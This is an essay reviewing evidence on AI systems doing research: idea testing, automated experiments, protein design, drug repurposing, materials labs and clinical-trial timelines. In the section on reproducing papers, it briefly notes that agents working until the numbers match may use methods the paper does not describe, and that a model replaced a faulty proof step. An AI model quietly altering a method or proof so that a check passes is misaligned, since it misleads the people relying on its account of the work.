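They used ideas for research on language models from an earlier study. Experts had written some of them, and an LLM agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Si and colleagues randomly assigned one idea each to 43 researchers, 19 of whom got a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without telling them which. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 experts, who did not know the source of the ideas either, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table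 compares their scores, out of 10, with those that reviewers had given the same ideas in the earlier study:

| Score | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. They ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The difference is significant for most of the scores if each review counts as an independent data point, but that is a generous assumption because each project received four or five reviews.

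Reading was a poor way to verify both kinds of idea. Scores before testing mostly correlated only weakly with scores after testing. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers first found more exciting tended to score lower on excitement afterwards. But testing takes far longer than reading. The reviews of one finished project took less than four hours in total, while carrying it out took 103 hours. At that rate, people would need about 250 working years to test 5,000 ideas.

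Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may propose ideas that hold up better, and training on the results of experiments could also help. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a collection of published papers turned into runnable tests, where an AI system's score is its improvement over the human researchers' method. In one experiment, a small model proposed ideas and a stronger model wrote the code. After training only on the results of such tests, the small model proposed ideas about as good as those of leading systems on the median test it had not trained on. This suggests that the fall in Si and colleagues' study is not a fixed property of LLMs, although the tests cover only ideas whose value a program can measure.

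### From 5,000 ideas to 21 successes

Testing thousands of ideas becomes practical if LLMs also write the code. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a system of LLM agents about a month and 16 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models). Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the reasoning and Claude 4 Opus wrote the code. The system tried to beat a published method on each of three tasks: finding out which agent in a group caused a failure, making an LLM produce text faster, and detecting AI-written text. Another LLM scored each idea for its likely value and how much could be learned by testing it, and the system tested the highest-scoring ideas. Three people checked the system's outputs.

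DeepScientist produced about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 (1.9%) improved on the existing method. The gains varied a lot. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 47.5% in one version of the first task, but the best method for the second task made text generation only 1.9% faster. A gain that small, found after hundreds of trials, may be partly luck, although the system ran further experiments on its successes.

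Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task and report a success rate of effectively zero. If all 300 failed, the true success rate for random ideas could still be as high as 1%, but it is unlikely to be 1.9%, because the chance of 300 failures would then be about 0.3%. Choosing ideas with an LLM therefore seems to have helped, but the test can't show by how much.

Coding errors explain part of the low success rate. In a sample of 300 failed tests, they ended about 60% early, and nearly all the others ran without improving on the existing method. If the same proportions hold for all the failures, about 450 of the 1,100 ideas got a proper test, and the 21 successes are 4.6% of those. If the ideas with faulty code were as good as the rest, perfect programming would have raised the number of successes from 21 to about 51, and more than nine in ten ideas would still have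 failed.

The search used over 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 950 per success. Weng and colleagues consider such a search practical where tests are quick, but not for training large models or developing drugs, where every failure is expensive.

### Which statements in an AI report are true?

Testing one method against another gives a number, but many research questions require interpreting data. Kosmos, built by some of the people who made Robin, takes a dataset and a broad question and works for up to 12 hours, switching between analysing the data and searching the literature. In an average run it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

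In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. Without seeing the code or papers behind a statement, the experts tried to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

| Type of statement | Share the experts supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
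| All | 79.4% |

These percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. Because only 19 statements were interpretations, the true accuracy for that type could be from about 35% to 80%. Still, readers usually want interpretations from a report, and these depend on the other statements. If errors were independent, an argument with one statement of each type would be entirely correct only 41% of the time.

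In one run, Kosmos took its interpretation further than the data allowed. It analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and its results closely matched an unpublished human analysis. Both found signs that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the cells were making new ones from scratch, but it couldn't do so from data that recorded the amount of each chemical and not how fast it was being made.

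Scientists who collaborated on the project estimated that the findings from a full run would have taken them about six months to produce. This estimate does not subtract the time needed to find out which fifth of the statements is wrong.

### Agents on open-ended questions

Research ideas are hardest to test by computer when the researcher must also decide what to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of new data differs from the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as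 they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. In DeepScientist's tests a year earlier, coding mistakes had been the most common cause of failure. The tasks differ, but newer models have probably made that result largely out of date.

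The agents' judgement was much weaker. Both started with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended type could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their API budget unspent.

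AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections as the experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A good verifier helps little if the system receiving its criticism can't find a better approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But they saw most of the same failures when they repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, though this time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They plan further runs with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse with reasoning turned off, which gives some reason to expect progress.

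### Peer review

Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases in which AI-written papers passed peer review. Sakana submitted three papers written by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed in advance. Intology reported that the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading meeting on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

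Getting a paper accepted is weak evidence that an AI system does good research reliably. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, and developers don't have to report rejections, so one announced acceptance may have taken many submissions.

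Every such submission takes reviewers' time. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers spent an average of 52 minutes on a short paper and its code. Kirgis and colleagues report that submissions to AI conferences have grown exponentially, so papers often go to reviewers with little experience of the subject. Even well-chosen reviewers do not check everything, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that they need not verify every line.

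AI reviewers could take over some of this work, but their verdicts often differ from those of people. Weng and colleagues had an LLM called DeepReviewer and three human experts assess five papers that DeepScientist wrote. DeepReviewer gave them an average score of 5.9 and would have accepted three. The experts gave them an average of 5.0, which is about the average for submissions to the conference whose scale they used. They also gave lower marks for soundness. DeepReviewer rejected all three available papers by AI Scientist-v2, which probably include the one that passed human review at the workshop.

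In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision, while a more lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts. The first reviewer was right, but both papers were bad, so rejecting everything would have been just as accurate. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts.

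AI systems can also repeat the work in a paper, which tests it more than reading it does. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. But rerunning a paper's original code on its original data only shows that they produce the published numbers, which will match even if the data are flawed.

Rebuilding the method from its description is a stricter test. In *Scientist World*, agents rebuild a paper's method until they recover its result, and other agents then verify the finished package. An agent that keeps working until the numbers match may end up using a method that the paper does not describe. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it replaced the faulty step of a proof while translating it into Lean. A failed reproduction is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have made its own mistake, as DeepScientist did in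 most of its failed tests.

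## Candidates tested in the laboratory

A computer can run a program seconds after a model writes it, but somebody has to make a protein or buy a drug before testing it. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the full loop in biomedicine, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

Laboratory tests can measure fairly directly whether better models need fewer trials. The hit rate, which is the share of laboratory-tested candidates that show the desired effect, plays the same role for trials as p does for attempts. If it rises from 0.1% to 16%, the average number of trials per hit falls from 1,000 to about 6, and the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit falls from 2,995 to 18. One company claims an improvement of about this size for antibody design.

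### Designing proteins that bind

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, usually another protein. Antibodies, which the immune system makes to fight infections, are binders, and many modern drugs are antibodies. To design a binder, researchers choose a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into a shape that fits the target. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington still tested tens of thousands of designs per target to find the small share that worked.

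A year later the same laboratory released RFdiffusion, which gradually turns random positions in space into a plausible protein, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) tested 95 designs for each of five targets and found binders for all five. The overall hit rate was 19%, roughly a hundred times that of the laboratory's older method on the same targets. AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, had hit rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets and produced no binder for an eighth. BindCraft, an open-source program published in 2025, had hit rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

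Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops whose shapes are difficult to predict. In Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company's model Chai-2 designed up to 20 antibodies or nanobodies (small antibody fragments) for each of 52 targets. The hit rate was 16%, and going from design to laboratory results took less than two weeks. According to Chai Discovery, earlier techniques consistently had hit rates below 0.1%. That figure describes the field in general, rather than older methods tested on the same 52 targets, so the size of the improvement is less certain than it is for RFdiffusion.

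The company also reports that almost half of the targets yielded a hit. If every design had had a 16% chance of working, 20 designs would have produced at least one hit for about 97% of the targets. The chance must therefore vary a lot from target to target, as Astra's success rate did across the Erdős conjectures. If Chai-2 made about the same number of designs for every target, roughly a third of its designs for the targets with hits worked, and six would usually have been enough to find one. For the other targets, 20 designs were too few, and it is unclear from this result whether 200 would have been enough.

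This variation also makes it risky to compare hit rates from different papers. RFdiffusion's 19% hit rate in 2023 is higher than Chai-2's 16% in 2025, but RFdiffusion designed simpler proteins for different targets. A developer can also raise its average hit rate by choosing easier targets.

### What counts as a hit

Researchers count a design as a hit if its measured binding passes some threshold, and laboratories set different thresholds. Watson and colleagues required at least half the signal of a protein already known to bind, and they used a fairly high concentration of each design, 10 micromolar. The concentration matters a great deal. If there is much more binder than target, then

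share of target bound = c / (c + K)

Here c is the concentration of the binder, and K, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which half of the target is bound. In a test at 10 micromolar, a weak binder with K = 10 micromolar covers half the target and a strong one with K = 10 nanomolar, a thousand times lower, covers 99.9%, so both might pass. At 10 nanomolar, the strong binder still covers half the target, but the weak one covers only 0.1%. A laboratory could therefore lower its hit rate sharply by testing the same designs at a lower concentration.

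Even strong binding doesn't show that a protein does anything useful. An antibody can attach to a part of a virus that the virus doesn't need to enter cells. It may also stick to other proteins in the body, clump in storage or provoke an immune reaction. Developers have to test for each of these problems separately, and every further requirement reduces the share of designs that pass.

The hit rate also leaves out designs that a computer rejected before anyone made them. Designers usually generate many more proteins than they test, and use a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, to check whether each one is likely to fold and bind as intended. Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* that this kind of filter raises the success rate nearly tenfold. Better computer checks therefore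 account for part of the fall in laboratory trials, because a larger share of the designs that reach the laboratory work.

### Learning from measurements

These protein models, which do not reason in language, learn from structures that researchers determined by X-ray crystallography and other experiments. Many of these structures are in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that has collected them since 1971. The number of trials fell from tens of thousands to tens partly because the models had learned from those earlier experiments. This fits the information bound, under which a reasoner can avoid tests only if the missing information already exists elsewhere.

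Progress in protein design is therefore good evidence that better models can reduce the number of trials, but weak evidence that better reasoning can. It also suggests that the reduction will be smaller where there is no large archive of relevant measurements. To learn what reasoning in language adds, researchers need to study systems that read papers and argue about hypotheses.

### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

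Google's Co-Scientist is the best-documented system of this kind. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents running on Gemini models. Some write hypotheses, some criticise them using web searches, and others compare them in pairs and rewrite the winners. The comparisons give each hypothesis an Elo rating, a score that goes up with each win, as in chess. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses written later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones.

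A model produced those ratings, so a better score doesn't guarantee a better hit rate. The team also asked experts to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three older models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but that is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

The team then used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked suggestions for testing on cells, and three of the five reduced the cells' survival. With only five drugs tested, this 60% hit rate is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

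The most potent of the three was binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma. In three of four leukaemia cell lines, concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar halved growth, while it took much more to do the same to the non-leukaemia cells. But the drug had shown limited benefit in an earlier clinical trial of patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it at the start of treatment instead. The cell test doesn't address that suggestion, because the trial's patients could have failed to benefit for reasons that cells in a dish don't reproduce.

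In another round, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, was active:

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 that halves growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nanomolar |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nanomolar |

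Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the non-leukaemia cells. In the same data, however, KIRA6 harmed the non-leukaemia cells at lower concentrations than it did two of the leukaemia lines. It is a hit in one of four cell lines, and whether it counts as a hit against leukaemia in general depends on the threshold.

Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, most of these worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict, but in KG-1a cells some of the drugs interfered with each other. Combinations are a promising use for such a system because there are too many for any laboratory to test one by one. The 2,300 drugs in the team's wider search across 34 cancer types, for example, form more than two million pairs.

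### Compared with what?

The leukaemia results don't show how much Co-Scientist contributed. The team did not test randomly chosen approved drugs, or drugs that the oncologists would have picked unaided. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so some random picks would probably have worked too. The oncologists also narrowed 30 suggestions to five, and a good oncologist could have picked strong candidates from a mediocre list. A fairer test would compare Co-Scientist's choices with random and expert ones on the same cells, with the source of each drug hidden.

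The closest comparison of this kind comes from work on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University, a co-author of the Co-Scientist paper, picked two drugs based on his own reading and decades of experience. Neither helped in tests on human liver cells. Of the three drugs that Co-Scientist recommended, two blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* also reports two successes out of three, for types of drug that alter how cells switch genes on and off.

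This result favours Co-Scientist, but five drugs are too few to establish much. If exactly two of the five work, picking three at random, as many as Co-Scientist chose, would include both 30% of the time. The comparison also involves only one expert. Repeating it with twenty experts and a hundred drugs would be far more convincing, and would probably still be cheap compared with developing one drug.

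Co-Scientist's best-known success was an explanation in microbiology, not a new drug. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces take tails from various viruses and use them to enter new hosts. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and two days later it returned five ranked explanations, with his team's at the top. Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

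Testing a model against an unpublished answer is a good method, and First Proof used it for mathematics. But comparing two days with a decade overstates the time saved, because the team spent much of that decade working to prove the hypothesis, and Co-Scientist supplied no experimental evidence for it. Co-Scientist also received a well-chosen question from people who already knew it had an interesting answer. If Penadés had started with the list of five, he would still have needed to run the experiments, but he would have had a very good candidate to test first.

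### Robin's fifteen candidates

Robin, the system that suggested ripasudil for dry AMD, completed two rounds of hypothesis and experiment. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, report that it read about 400 papers and proposed 30 candidates, of which the team tested the top five (the announcement by Rodriques and colleagues gives ten for this round). Given the first results, Robin proposed more candidates, and the team tested another ten. Fifteen is a small number of drugs to test to find one with a clear effect on cells. However, the experiment compared each drug only with the solvent alone, to show whether the drug works. Nobody tested a comparison group of drugs chosen by other means, so the results don't show whether Robin is good at choosing drugs.

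The first hit, Y-27632, was also not entirely new. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's suggestion to a single paper in its literature search, which had already reported that the compound improved phagocytosis in donated human retinal cells. Robin's contribution was to connect that paper to dry AMD and then to find the second hit, ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme and which doctors already use in the eye. This is useful, and it resembles how OpenAI's model combined earlier papers to construct a non-sofic group.

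Robin's analysis of the results was a weak point. In the 2025 preprint, Robin found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, far above the 1.75-fold increase that human analysts found and the 1.89-fold increase that Robin found later. Much of this kind of analysis is deciding which cells to count, and Robin's answers can vary between runs even with identical data and instructions. Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and look for agreement, but several runs may contain the same mistake.

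Rodriques and colleagues added in May 2026 that the team had since tested the approach in cells taken directly from human retinas. Robin also suggested an experimental compound called KL001, which would increase phagocytosis by acting on the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody has given KL001 to people, so it is much further from being a treatment than ripasudil.

### One strategy out of 108

In July 2026 Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers and that researchers have failed to block despite decades of attempts. Overnight the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them. Researchers had been trying to dissolve certain clusters of proteins that switch on the gene for MYC. The strategy Co-Scientist kept was to glue them together instead, until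 the cell can no longer read the DNA inside. This account comes from Infobae, an Argentine news site, which based it on a *Nature* article of 24 September.

The figure of one in 108 measures how strict the system's own filter was on one occasion. It is not a hit rate, because the report mentions no laboratory test of any of the strategies. Nobody knows whether the one that passed works, or whether some of the 107 rejected ones would have.

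Pertl and her colleague Kalon Overholt had also spent almost an hour correcting the system before it started. It had treated the protein clusters as the drug instead of the target, and as always switching genes on, although some switch genes off. If nobody had known the biology well enough to notice these errors, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem.

Some weeks later Pertl repeated the request, adding the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. Infobae takes this as a sign that the idea was viable only if the cost of testing it was ignored. A more favourable interpretation is that ruling out ideas the budget can't cover helps the student. Both interpretations assume that the system estimated the cost correctly. The system's output varies, so the different result from a single rerun could also be due to chance.

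### An enzyme system with no known function

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) presents the first result from Anthropic's own biology laboratory. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA. The company wanted to see whether AI agents could find such oddities systematically.

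About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they picked out 3,500 of the enzymes, then narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase and an unidentified protein. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for this kind of search.

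People then ran the experiments. Anthropic says the results suggest that the system, which it calls ART, might be programmable like CRISPR. It also says the system's function is still unknown. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the finding preliminary and said it may be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but told reporters that they do not demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening. Outside scientists had not reviewed the preprint.

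The "discovery" includes two claims. The first is that the repeats exist next to these genes. The agents sped up this part of the work, and anyone with the database can quickly check the result. The second is that the system edits genes or does something equally useful, which remains unconfirmed until experiments show what the proteins do inside a virus or a bacterium.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. If Claude had learned from those conversations, the 21 hours would be weak evidence of how fast agents can find something nobody has noticed. Buckmaster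 raised a similar question about OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes equations.

Sharing work with a model doesn't prove that the model learned from it, and the agents could have found the repeats in the database on their own. Anthropic could test this by giving the same task to a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's first conversation about the repeats. Either way, his work makes it more likely that the repeats are real and worth studying, but it also makes it harder to call the finding new.

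### Generated data as evidence

If Claude had invented the repeats, anyone who looked in the database would have noticed, because the sequences there come from real organisms. The mistake would be much harder to catch if a model had also generated some of the data.

In an article in the journal *Patterns*, summarised by ScienceAlert, the computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes between treating an AI output as an idea to test and treating it as a measurement. A mistaken idea wastes time and money, or makes researchers discard a drug that would have worked, but a mistake treated as a measurement becomes part of the evidence. Researchers may want generated data because it can fill gaps in an experiment, protect patients' privacy, stand in for a comparison group or reduce the number of animals they use.

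Adding model-generated measurements to real ones can make a chance result look like strong evidence. Suppose the average of ten real measurements of a drug's effect is only one standard error above zero, which happens easily by chance. (The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value.) A researcher then has a model generate 90 more measurements with the same average and spread. The calculated standard error shrinks by a factor of about three, because it depends on the square root of the number of measurements. The effect now appears to be more than three standard errors from zero, a result that chance alone would produce about once in 600 experiments, even though the generated measurements added no information about the drug.

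Burger worries more about models distorting real data during processing than about completely invented results. Software has to clean and interpret the signals from modern instruments before anyone can read them. A generative model used in one of those steps could strengthen a faint signal or smooth away a real one, and the researcher would have trouble noticing. For example, AlphaFold 3 can generate orderly structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, though it often gives these structures low confidence scores.

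Generated data can still be useful. Researchers can measure a random sample of the cases that the model filled in, then use the differences between the measured and generated values to correct the result and its margin of error. This can reduce the number of laboratory measurements, but some are still needed. Burger also accepts that a hallucination could lead to a real discovery by accident, as laboratory mistakes sometimes have.

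### Crystals on paper and in the furnace

Materials scientists often check a predicted crystal by calculating its energy. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of known materials with the same elements has lower energy. In Google DeepMind's GNoME project, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict stability, checked its best candidates with a standard approximation to the Schrödinger equation, and retrained it on the results (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). They found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials, and about 381,000 of these were still stable when also compared with one another.

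By the end, more than 80% of the structures that the network selected passed the calculation, compared with about 1% in earlier work. The paper calls this a hit rate, but the tests were done by computer. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, so at least some of the predictions were right. That doesn't show how many of the other 380,000 could be made or would be useful. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time.

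The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was an attempt to make predicted materials automatically. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. Software chose the recipes, interpreted the X-ray patterns and changed the recipe when a product was wrong. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days.

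Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reexamined the same data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new material. They found errors in the automatic X-ray analysis, some of which an experienced chemist would have seen at once. They also argued that about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds. The predictions were based on crystals in which each element has its own fixed place. In real crystals, similar elements often share places at random, and the ordered and disordered versions can give very similar X-ray patterns.

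Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, and replied that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. That is a fair defence of the robots, which did carry out hundreds of steps without help, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new. The success rate for making new materials was either 71% or zero, depending on who interpreted the patterns, and making samples faster could not settle that disagreement.

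### What robots can and cannot speed up

Several companies, including Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences, are investing in automated laboratories. Although Google DeepMind has an interest in the outcome, its essay cautions that these laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. Cells still need time to grow, and chemical reactions need time to finish.

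Suppose one round of an experiment takes ten days: two for planning and analysis, two for handling samples and six for growing cells. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly and robots handled the samples instantly, a round would still take six days, only 1.7 times as fast as before.

Robots help more by running many trials at once. In the earlier search among 1,024 hypotheses, each of the ten halving trials depends on the result of the one before, so the search takes 60 days at six days per round. A robot that tests all 1,024 separately in one round finishes in six days but needs about a hundred times as many trials. An automated laboratory can make good reasoning less important when trials are cheap and independent, but choosing trials carefully still saves more when each one uses an expensive material or a scarce patient sample.

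Automation also requires instructions exact enough for a machine. Robin writes outlines of experiments, which people have to turn into working protocols. The biologist Ross King, quoted by Infobae, says the protocols AI systems write are usually not very good and are more like recipes. An experienced technician can fill in what a recipe leaves out, but a robot can't unless somebody has written that knowledge down.

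How much time an automated laboratory saves depends on how long the measurement takes. In Robin's test, the cells spent one hour with a drug and three more with the beads they were supposed to engulf, so a laboratory with cells ready could run a round in a day. But automation can't shorten the years that dry AMD takes to destroy a person's sight.

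## Clinical trials and the pace of discovery

A new drug has to pass trials in people before doctors can routinely use it. For most drugs, these trials take longer than all the earlier steps combined, so finding candidates faster speeds up medicine less than one might expect.

### Why the slowest step sets the pace

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation can't save more time than that part took. Suppose a fraction f of the total time goes to a step that becomes s times as fast. The other steps still take a fraction 1 − f of the original time, and the faster step takes f/s, so

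speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This formula, now called Amdahl's law, also applies to drug development. Suppose a programme takes ten years, two for ideas and design and eight for testing and approval, so that f = 0.2. If AI makes the ideas and design ten times faster, the programme takes 8.2 years. If AI makes them instant, it takes eight years, a speed-up of only 1.25. To finish ten times faster, the whole programme, including the trials, would have to fit into one year.

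The example probably understates the share of time spent on testing. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) reports that the trials alone take about a decade and cost more than $1 billion on average, and that about 90% of drugs never get through them. For cancer drugs, the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and a chance of success below 5%.

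Amdahl's law gives the time for one programme, not the number of new drugs per year. A company that could design molecules instantly might start twice as many programmes and, eight years later, would get twice as many results. But it would also need twice as many patients and hospitals, and twice the trial budget.

A company can get more approved drugs from the same number of programmes if its candidates are better. It needs ten programmes on average for each approved drug if each programme has a 10% chance of approval, and five if the chance is 20%. The average is 1/p, as for repeated attempts, but each attempt now takes years. Doubling the chance of approval therefore doubles the number of approved drugs without shortening any trial, which is a much larger gain than instant design provides.

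### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Drugs go through three main phases of trials. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has estimated the share of drugs that usually move on from each phase. The table compares those estimates with early results for AI-discovered drugs. The FDA's figures come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows AI-discovered drugs. The counts for AI-discovered drugs come from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

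| Phase | Main question | Usual share that move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | about 70% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | about 33% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25% to 30% | no results yet |

Jayatunga and colleagues collected these early results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They reviewed drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 that had entered trials since 2015, though most of those trials were still in progress. They argued that the phase 1 results show AI is very good at designing or finding molecules with the properties a drug needs.

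The size of the phase 1 advantage depends on the usual success rate it is compared with. ProMarket puts that rate at about half, and the FDA puts it at 70%. If AI drugs were no better than usual, the chance of at least 21 successes in 24 would be about one in 7,000 at ProMarket's rate and about one in 25 at the FDA's. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, also object that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

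Phase 2 results do not yet show whether AI produces better drug candidates. They cover only ten drugs, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which is compatible with a large improvement or none. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs and eliminates it, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. An AI system can therefore design an excellent molecule that fails in phase 2 because its target turns out not to matter.

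A higher phase 1 success rate also has a limited benefit, because it reduces only the number of drugs that have to enter phase 1, where trials are smallest and shortest. At the FDA's rates, about 16 drugs have to enter phase 1, and 11 have to enter phase 2, for each one that succeeds in phase 3. Raising the phase 1 rate to 88% would reduce the number entering phase 1 to about 13, but 11 would still have to enter phase 2. Doubling the phase 2 rate would halve the number entering both phase 1 and phase 2, as long as the phase 3 rate didn't fall.

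The investment data firm PitchBook is more optimistic. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, it expects AI to "nearly double" success rates for drugs that enter trials. If the usual phase 1 success rate is one half, raising it to 88% would multiply the overall rate by about 1.75. The forecast could therefore come true without progress in phase 2, as long as success rates after phase 1 don't fall when more drugs get that far.

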